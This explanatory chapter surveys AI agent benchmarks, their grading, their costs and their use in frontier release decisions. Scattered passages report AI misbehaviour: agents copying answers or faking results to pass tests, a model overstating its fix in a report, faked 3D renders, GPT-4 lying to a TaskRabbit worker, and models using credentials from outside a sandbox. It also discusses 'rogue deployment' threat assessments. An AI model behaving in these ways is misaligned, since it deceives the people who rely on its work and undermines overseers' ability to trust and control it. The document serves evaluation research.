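Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6%. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

A win-or-tie rate depends on the quality of the human work. A model can win with an unusable report if the professional's was worse, or lose with one that a client would accept. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost. These experts rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and about 29% bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23% of ratings, they preferred GPT-5's version. The share of usable work was therefore well above the win-or-tie rate.

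A win-or-tie rate of 50% is also slightly lower than two equally good professionals would get against each other. If they tie in 10% of comparisons, each wins 45% and has a win-or-tie rate of 55%.

The results can also be used to estimate how much time a model saves. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the model's version isn't good enough. With w as the share of comparisons that the model wins, the expected time is

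model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time.

GPT-5 won 39% of the comparisons, so w was 0.39. The model took about 4.5 minutes, the review took 109 minutes, and an expert working alone took 404 minutes. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as the expert, but review and rework took up nearly all of the time saved. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the comparisons, would have slowed the expert down. The estimate leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

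GDPval gives the model only one turn. The model can run code and search the web while it works, but it can't ask a question, show a draft or respond to criticism. The request also contains all the necessary context, which real requests often don't. A second version, also with one turn, cuts the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on it because it struggled to work out what was missing.

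Claude Opus 4.1 is now several generations old, so its 47.6% is a historical starting point and not the current state of the benchmark.

### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, appeared in the same month as GDPval and reported a very different result. The benchmark has 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, music and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours for a project and charged a median of $200.

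Three people compare each result with the professional's version and the brief, and the majority decides. The agent's work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and if "a reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

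The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Experts preferred GPT-5's work in 39% of GDPval comparisons, but judges accepted its work on only 1.7% of the freelance projects.

This gap probably comes mainly from the type of work rather than stricter judging, since both benchmarks compare the model's work with a professional's and give credit for a tie. GDPval contains many documents and spreadsheets, while a freelance project may require a video, a 3D model or a playable game. Agents in 2025 could write the code for these but were bad at seeing or hearing what was wrong with the result. One delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and damaged or unusable files in 17.6%. The few successes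 were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection.

Later results don't support greater length as another explanation. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports that success did not fall as the time a professional needed increased. Models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take people hours. A METR-style time horizon therefore fits these projects badly. On GDPval, by contrast, models did worse on longer tasks.

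In the same update, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the rise came from better harnesses, which gave the agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety budgeted $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for each of the other two because Fable 5 costs more to run. It's therefore unclear how much of Fable 5's lead comes from the model alone.

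Four months later, the best score was far higher. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published comparison in November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds, so the top score does not mean that AI could do 41.3% of freelance work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that score higher on this benchmark and GDPval to be more useful, but say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

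### A strict rubric in sudo L7

PaperBench gives an agent credit for each part it gets right. *sudo L7*, a November 2026 paper by Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues from the data company Surge AI, presents a benchmark in which one missed criterion can fail the whole attempt. Its 60 tasks, written by senior software engineers, contain vague requests such as "make this faster", and the best response may be a patch, a warning or a question. Of the 1,287 criteria, 374 are essential. An attempt that misses any of these fails, as with FrontierCode's blockers, and meeting one only partly counts as a miss.

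More than half of the essential criteria concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the user asks for a typo fix in a configuration file. Deploying the fix could replace equipment that distributes the site's traffic, and the agent has to say so. In another, the user of a charity app wants donors to be able to split their donations. Claude Opus 5.5 built this feature and ran 267 tests, all of which passed. But the app already had the feature, so the project now had two versions of it to maintain.

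Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. The differences among these three could be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol came next with 33.9%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. The engineers built each task around a point where a leading model had failed, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of engineering requests.

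A strict pass rate can be low even when an agent does most things right. The tasks have about six essential criteria on average. If an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.9⁶, or 53%, of attempts. Averaging its marks across the criteria would give 90%. The imaginary agent that scored 50% in the PaperBench example would fail under the strict rule, because the main finding would surely be essential.

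Epoch AI's tests on its own office work show that a rubric score does not measure how much of the work AI could take over. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models averaged 65% on the rubric for tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. But when Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

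The strict rule is closer to what an employer needs, because somebody still has to find and repair any missing part. Averaged marks, like OSWorld 2.0's partial score, are mainly useful for showing progress while every agent fails. The strict rule also relies heavily on the task's author, who decides which criteria are essential, and on the judge. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of leaves, but under the strict rule one wrong fail fails the whole attempt. If a judge wrongly failed 15% of the criteria that an agent had met, a perfect attempt at a task with six essential criteria would pass only 38% of the time. Fable 5.2's score of 52.2% suggests that such errors are rarer than this, or that they cluster in a few attempts.

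### Model judges and human judges

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing how often it agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other.

| Benchmark | What the judge decides | Model and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Does the work meet this criterion? | 83% | – |
| GDPval | Whose work is better? | 66% | 71% |
| sudo L7 | Does the work meet this criterion? | 85–86% | 85% |
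| Remote Labor Index | Would a client accept the work? | – | 94.4% |

In GDPval, a judge's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, averaged over all the work they judged. Two judges tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' 71% agreement shows that they often disagree about which work is better. The model judge agrees with the experts only slightly less than they agree with each other, but this is a low standard.

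The 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index is almost no evidence that the judges agreed on which work to accept. They rejected nearly everything in 2025, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested more experienced judges and longer reviews in response. In 2025, judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on a project that had taken a professional 29 hours on average. That is enough time to notice an empty file but possibly not a subtle mistake in an architect's drawing. Such mistakes matter more now that the best model passes 41.3% of projects.

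The result for sudo L7 also needs some caution. It comes from five tasks, and when the three candidate model judges were unanimous, the engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. GPT-6 Sol, the judge that Heiner and colleagues used for the leaderboard, was not one of the three in the published comparison. In choosing the better of two attempts, the candidates agreed with an engineer on 9, 13 and 14 of 15 pairs, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 14.

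A model judge that matches human ratings of older models can still be wrong about newer ones. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens a freelance project's files in real applications, and adjusted it until it matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3% for four earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. These scores were two to three times too high, but the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track relative progress.

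In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge that looks only at the picture will rate the work highly. It has to open the 3D file and inspect the shape to discover the fake. Current models are weak at operating 3D software, so a model judge tends to miss the same faults as the agent it grades.

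Writing can mislead a judge in a similar way. Heiner and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model judges tend to prefer longer answers and their own writing, and that the order of the answers affects their choice. GDPval's judge, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it graded strong OpenAI models, which fits a preference for its own style. None of the four benchmarks measured the effect of a confident tone separately, and Starace and colleagues left testing their judge against deliberately deceptive work to later research. Presentation also influences human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval partly because its documents looked better, though appearance is a legitimate part of the quality of a slide deck.

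One defense is to give the judge evidence to check the agent's account against. In sudo L7, the judge reads the full trajectory, runs the code and compares the final report with both. In one task, a user wanted trustworthy fraud labels in a set of training data. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the data than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although it knew of remaining errors. Opus's attempt failed. Sonnet reported the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added, and what it could not repair without the actual data.

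## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the cost of agent tests

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index pay people to judge each result. Automatic graders avoid that expense, but running an agent still costs far more than asking a model the same number of questions. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, led by researchers at Princeton University and presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports its costs in unusual detail. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt.

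### One system for nine benchmarks

Few earlier results allowed a fair comparison between models. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the chosen models in the same harness. Setting up a single benchmark could take a week of work, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more.

The team wrote software that can run any agent that has a small Python interface. It runs attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, so an evaluation takes only hours, and it records every call to a model and adds up the cost. Many of the faults the team had to fix were unrelated to the agents' abilities. GPT-5's reasoning didn't work at first in the library that connected the harnesses to different companies' models. OpenAI removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini, which broke several harnesses. Some providers switched to a different model under the same name without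 notice.

### Accuracy and cost on one plot

The leaderboard plots each agent's accuracy against its cost. The case for doing this comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper first released in 2024 by some of the same researchers. They reran three complex coding agents on HumanEval: LDB, which debugs its own code, Reflexion, which writes down why an attempt failed before trying again, and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions. They compared these agents with three simple strategies:

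- *Retry* calls the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests in the problem.
- *Warming* does the same but makes the model's choices a little more random each time.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was as accurate as the best complex agent, within the margin of error. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone can't show whether an agent's design is better, because anyone can raise it by paying for more tries. The accuracy of DeepMind's AlphaCode, for example, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

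Retrying works well on HumanEval because the agent can use the example tests to decide when to stop. Many real tasks have no such signal, and the researchers accept that planning and reflection may help on harder problems such as those in SWE-bench. Their result is a reason to report cost, but it is weak evidence against complex agents in general. METR (2026) describes another way to control for spending, which is to compare agents' scores at the same expenditure.

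The *Pareto frontier* on the leaderboard's plots consists of the agents that no other agent beats on both accuracy and cost. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and scored two points higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, though a very cheap model can be on it despite low accuracy. The order also depends on current prices, and OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. The team therefore also plots accuracy against the number of tokens.

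Many of the accuracy gains along the frontier could be due to chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard's records for seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 steps from one frontier agent to the next more expensive one, the gain was not statistically significant. On its 48 SWE-bench tasks, the top agent cost $170.78 and another agent cost $34.16. The less expensive agent scored 14.6 points lower, but even this difference was not significant.

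The number of tasks explains why. Suppose one agent solves six tasks that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur with probability 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%, just below the usual 5% limit. With five such tasks instead of six, the probability is 6.3%. A gap on this benchmark therefore has to be at least 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points, to be significant, and usually more, because each agent tends to solve some tasks that the other fails.

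The team also compared models with different amounts of reasoning. The summary of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the detailed results are weaker, with accuracy equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Small drops may also be due to chance, because some of the benchmarks had so few tasks. It is safer to conclude that extra reasoning often did not improve accuracy. Newer models seem to use it better. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's score on a mixed set of tests rises from 43 at low effort to 57 at the maximum. But the score is 55 at both of the settings just below the maximum, even though the model writes a quarter more text at the higher one.

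### Errors in the logs

The Princeton team wanted to know how agents had reached their scores, so they used a language model to search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks. People then checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents had typed in plausible results to pass the tests.

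The logs also showed differences between failures that get the same pass-or-fail score. A web agent gets a zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card number. In customer-service tasks, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. Other failures weren't entirely the agent's fault. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, where agents are instructed not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence.

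The most expensive discovery was that an agent from τ-bench's official code had some of the test tasks among the examples in its prompt. The team noticed this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard them.

### What one evaluation costs

The basic calculation is

cost = number of tasks × attempts per task × price per attempt.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, lists what one run of each benchmark cost on the leaderboard, with a single attempt at most tasks:

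| Benchmark | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | $22 | $180 |

According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the most expensive GAIA run got 28.5% of the questions right, while a different agent got 57.6% right for $1,686.

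Most of these runs used models from 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the price of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort at $7.09 per task on its Coding Agent Index, a combination of three benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis *Coding Agent Index* methodology lists 303 tasks with three attempts each. If $7.09 is a fair average for one attempt, the evaluation costs

303 × 3 × $7.09 = $6,445.

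Eight attempts per task, enough to estimate pass^8, would cost about $17,200. Repeating them in a second harness would bring the total to $34,400. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score but cost about two-thirds more per task, so running it in both harnesses would cost roughly $57,000.

Longer tasks cost more per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, so one attempt at all 108 tasks costs almost $7,800. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, or up to $36,000 for 240 projects.

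The price of an attempt also tends to grow faster than its length, because the model rereads the conversation at every step. Providers give a discount for text that the model has already processed, which they keep in a cache. Srinivasan and Menzies compute the price as

price = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O.

I is the total number of input tokens, R the number read from the cache, W the number newly stored there, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of the corresponding kind of token.

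GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million ordinary input tokens, $1 for cached ones and $12.50 for newly stored ones. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and the provider caches all of them. A 50-step run stores 100,000 tokens and rereads 2.45 million, for an input cost of $3.70. A 100-step run stores 200,000 and rereads 9.9 million, for $12.40, more than three times as much.

Without the cache discount, the 50-step attempt would appear to cost $25.50. Srinivasan and Menzies found an accounting error of this kind on the leaderboard, which listed a run at $489.29 when they calculated its cost as $41.76.

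Grading also costs money on some benchmarks. Hugging Face estimates that one attempt by o1 at all 20 PaperBench papers costs about $8,000, plus $1,320 for the model judge. Using o1 as the judge would raise the grading cost to about $16,600. Running an evaluation also takes staff time. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model, which should take a day, but often has to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

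### What it costs to build a benchmark

Developers rarely publish what they spent on building a benchmark, but their descriptions of the work give a rough idea of the labor:

| Benchmark | Work | Approximate labor |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | Building 150 tasks | Over 6,000 hours |
| OSWorld | Building 369 tasks and their graders | 1,800 hours |
| GDPval | Professionals' own work on 220 tasks | 1,500 hours |
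| GAIA | Writing and checking 466 questions | 930 hours |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | Reviewing and repairing flagged tasks | 404 hours |

Human baselines add to the cost of agent tests. METR usually collects about four human attempts per task, so HCAST probably required several hundred attempts. For RE-Bench, experts made 71 attempts, each limited to eight hours, for a total of at most about 570 hours.

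Much of the labor goes into tasks that nobody will use. SWE-bench discarded 80% of the code changes that had passed its first filter, though programs did most of the filtering. Developers did 5,097 reviews to screen tasks for OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified, or nine to ten for each usable task. Scale AI paid experts to rewrite the issues in SWE-bench Pro, but a later repair removed 12% of the public tasks.

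Once people have spent weeks writing PaperBench's rubrics, a model can apply them, but GDPval's main results require expert judges every time. The experts make nine judgments for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total, and each judgment takes over an hour. One ranking can cover several models, but a model released later requires a new round of judging. The Remote Labor Index takes only about 140 hours of judging per agent because its judges spend minutes on each project.

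### Why agent tests stay expensive

Researchers have made static benchmarks much cheaper to run. Hugging Face describes a 100-question version of MMLU that estimates the full score with an error of about 2%, and a way to get nearly the same ranking on another large suite with 100 to 200 times less computing. Agent benchmarks already have few tasks, and each task takes a long series of actions, so the best reductions so far are only 2- to 3.5-fold.

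Evaluators also have to replace agent benchmarks as models improve, and the replacements tend to have longer tasks. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, whose solutions need about 5.5 times as much code, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. By the time of its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, the company had replaced DeepSWE with a version of FrontierCode. On Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, an agent may work on a task for up to 20 hours, and evaluators run each task five times. New tasks also need new graders, which people have to check for the faults that earlier benchmarks had.

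Changing the tests can raise the cost of evaluating the same model. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on Artificial Analysis' general index in September 2026 and $6.24 in November, at the same token prices. The increase is probably due to Artificial Analysis revising the index between those dates.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-6 Astra could run the $6,445 coding evaluation for $640 to $1,290 a year later. But evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, which are often more expensive. The Decoder reported that a full run of the general index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher.

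Models could also reduce the cost of building benchmarks, though for now they seem better at checking and extending tasks than at deciding what to test. GPT-4o wrote useful extra tests for SWE-bench at about $1.60 a task, and AI agents helped find broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. But when models designed whole evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Testing on fewer tasks

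An evaluator can save money by leaving out tasks that do little to distinguish agents. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help rank them. A task is most informative when the chance of success, p, is near one half, because p(1 − p) is then largest. Ndzomga therefore ran new agents only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved.

This removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and kept the rankings largely intact. Even when the new agents used an unfamiliar harness, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predicted scores were much less reliable, explaining 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest test but 65% with an unfamiliar harness. The method failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range. It also needs full results from at least five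 to ten agents, and a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy.

Choosing tasks at random is simpler but riskier. On CORE-Bench, the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.78 for random subsets and fell to 0.59 for the worst, compared with 0.90 for Ndzomga's method. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), random sets of 40 tasks ordered about 94% of pairs correctly, with an error of 3.5 points in the scores. This is accurate enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but the scores of many leading models differ by less than 3.5 points.

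A subset that reproduces the full ranking also reproduces its errors. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how well a ranking would hold up with other tasks and harnesses. For n tasks and h harnesses, they define the reliability of a ranking of models as

reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n × h)).

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative performance depends on the task, H measures how much it depends on the harness, and E is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × h) but leaves H/h unchanged. On the Princeton leaderboard, where most benchmarks have only two harnesses, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

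Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A company choosing between finished products can therefore rely on the ranking more than a researcher comparing the models inside them can.

For a general ranking of models, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over more benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, nine benchmarks give a projected reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for one. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine would cost $8,144 instead of over $47,000 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

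A buyer who only needs one good agent can save more by dropping weak candidates early. In *successive halving*, the evaluator spends the same small amount on every agent, drops the worse half, and repeats this with the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this on the SWE-bench records. The method usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, at 6.6% of the cost of a full evaluation. That target is lenient because the benchmark has so few tasks, and the simulation assumed that the buyer knew the cost of each attempt in advance.

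### Who can still pay

Even a $34,400 evaluation is a minor expense for a developer that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, but universities, journalists and public institutes have much less to spend. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost over $150,000, and repeating the Princeton evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000.

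Independent evaluators already leave gaps in their testing. The Princeton team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected a bill of about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project. It has since paused tests of new models to work on reliability. In May 2026, METR had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it says its capacity is too limited to cover every model. Outside evaluators may also need help from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI, for example, gave the Princeton team credits to run its models.

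Sharing complete records lets other researchers study the results without paying for the runs again. The Princeton team published its logs. Ndzomga, Hardy and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Menzies all used data from the leaderboard. Ndzomga recommends that every leaderboard publish one file with a row for each combination of agent and task. Publishing this file would cost almost nothing once the runs are finished.

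## Agent tests in decisions about frontier models

Developers and governments pay for agent tests because the results now influence whether a company releases a new model and with which safeguards. Developers usually publish the results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks that comes out with the model.

### Why agent tests became central

Static benchmarks such as MMLU no longer separate the best models. The contents of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list MMLU only in a multilingual version, along with agent tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode and OSWorld 2.0.

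Anthropic reports in its economic research that the share of GitHub projects coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These users need to know whether the agent finishes the work, which a multiple-choice score can't show.

Many of the harms that safety researchers fear are actions a model might take. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. An exam could test whether a model can describe such a deployment, but only an agent test can show whether it can carry one out. Biological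 weapons are a partial exception, because a model could do harm just by giving a person good advice.

Agent tests are also useful in training. Reinforcement learning, which Newsroom America credits with the gains in coding and mathematics, requires a way to recognize success, and the grader of an agent test provides one. Faults in the grader distort the score and can also teach the model to exploit them, which is why Anthropic's September card includes a review of cheating and lying in training environments.

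### ARC Evals and GPT-4

The first widely known agent tests of a model before its release took place in early 2023. ARC Evals, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI. The team wanted to know whether the model could get money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and keep itself running. The testers put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.

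GPT-4 failed at the overall goal but completed some of the steps. In the best-known episode, with some help from the researchers, it asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported the failure and the limits of the test. ARC Evals had not tested the final version of the model or trained the model further for these tasks, so a better-prepared agent might have done more. In August 2023, the team published a fuller study with 12 tasks and four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

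### Secret strings and simulated networks

*Cybench*, which Zhang, Perry and colleagues released in 2024, tests a narrower danger. It has 40 security challenges from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants look for a weakness in a practice system. Each system contains a secret string, called the flag, and the agent passes if it submits the right one. Grading is easy because a flag is almost impossible to guess and the grader only has to compare two strings. But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent obtained it, so an agent that finds a published solution also passes.

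The competitions also provide a human baseline: the fastest team's time on each challenge, which ranges from a few minutes to more than a day. In 2024, no agent working without hints solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the challenges. The contents of Anthropic's September 2026 card list four cyber capability tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), but not Cybench.

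A real intrusion requires many successes in a row, and a single challenge doesn't test that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, therefore built simulated networks in which each step depends on earlier ones. One imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, so an agent that doesn't finish is still scored on how far it got.

In March 2026, the institute compared models released over 18 months. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

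These results show that a cap on spending can make a model look much less capable than it is. The simulated network had no defenders who would notice an intruder and respond, so the test leaves open whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

### One release in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Tests of dangerous abilities are therefore relevant to deciding who may use each version, as well as whether to release the model.

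Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company adopted version 3.0 in February 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that this version puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an assessment of the overall risk. By August, Anthropic had updated the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

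The card for version 5.2 has the same main chapters as the September card for version 5.1, which links tests to dangers as follows:

| Danger | Main tests | Conclusion for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Exercises with human participants, automated biology tests | Above the CB-1 threshold, below CB-2 |
| AI speeding up AI research | CoBench (an internal measure), the trend in general ability, METR's outside tests | Low risk |
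| Harmful actions by a misaligned model | Automated audits of behavior, covert side tasks | Low risk, previously "very low" |
| Cyberattacks | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | Strongest abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Manipulation of the public | A simulated influence campaign | Inconclusive |

A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

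Anthropic said it changed "very low" to "low" because uncertainty had grown after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The change did not come from a score.

Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, had not reached the threshold for speeding up AI research, and posed a low risk from misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the decision on CB-2, tentatively accepts the one on misalignment, and rejects the one on AI research.

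Little of the evidence on CB-2 comes from benchmark scores. Teams of people worked with the model for up to 16 hours, and graders rated their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the result but objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed the threshold.

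The 5.2 card also reports tests of what the model tends to do, including whether it leaves its sandbox or publishes harmful material to public software registries. Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These tests bear on the misalignment rating, but a low rate is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside a test.

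The scores that attract the most attention at a release, such as Fable 5.2's result on FrontierCode, have no safety threshold. They matter indirectly, because a large jump in general ability would be a reason to expect a jump in dangerous abilities too.

### OpenAI's framework and the EU Code

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks dangers from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, for example, if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI uses automated tests that it can repeat often and adds slower investigations, such as expert testing, where it needs them. An internal advisory group then weighs the evidence and makes a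 recommendation to the company's leaders, so test results inform the decision but don't settle it, as at Anthropic.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They should use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full ability, guard against models that deceive their evaluators, involve independent evaluators in most cases, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a passing score.

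Developers write their own frameworks to meet these rules. Anthropic explains in a separate document how it complies with both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it uses outside evaluators under that document. The same outside experts often advise both developers and governments. METR, for example, has tested models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the UK institute, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

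### Few results carry over to the next card

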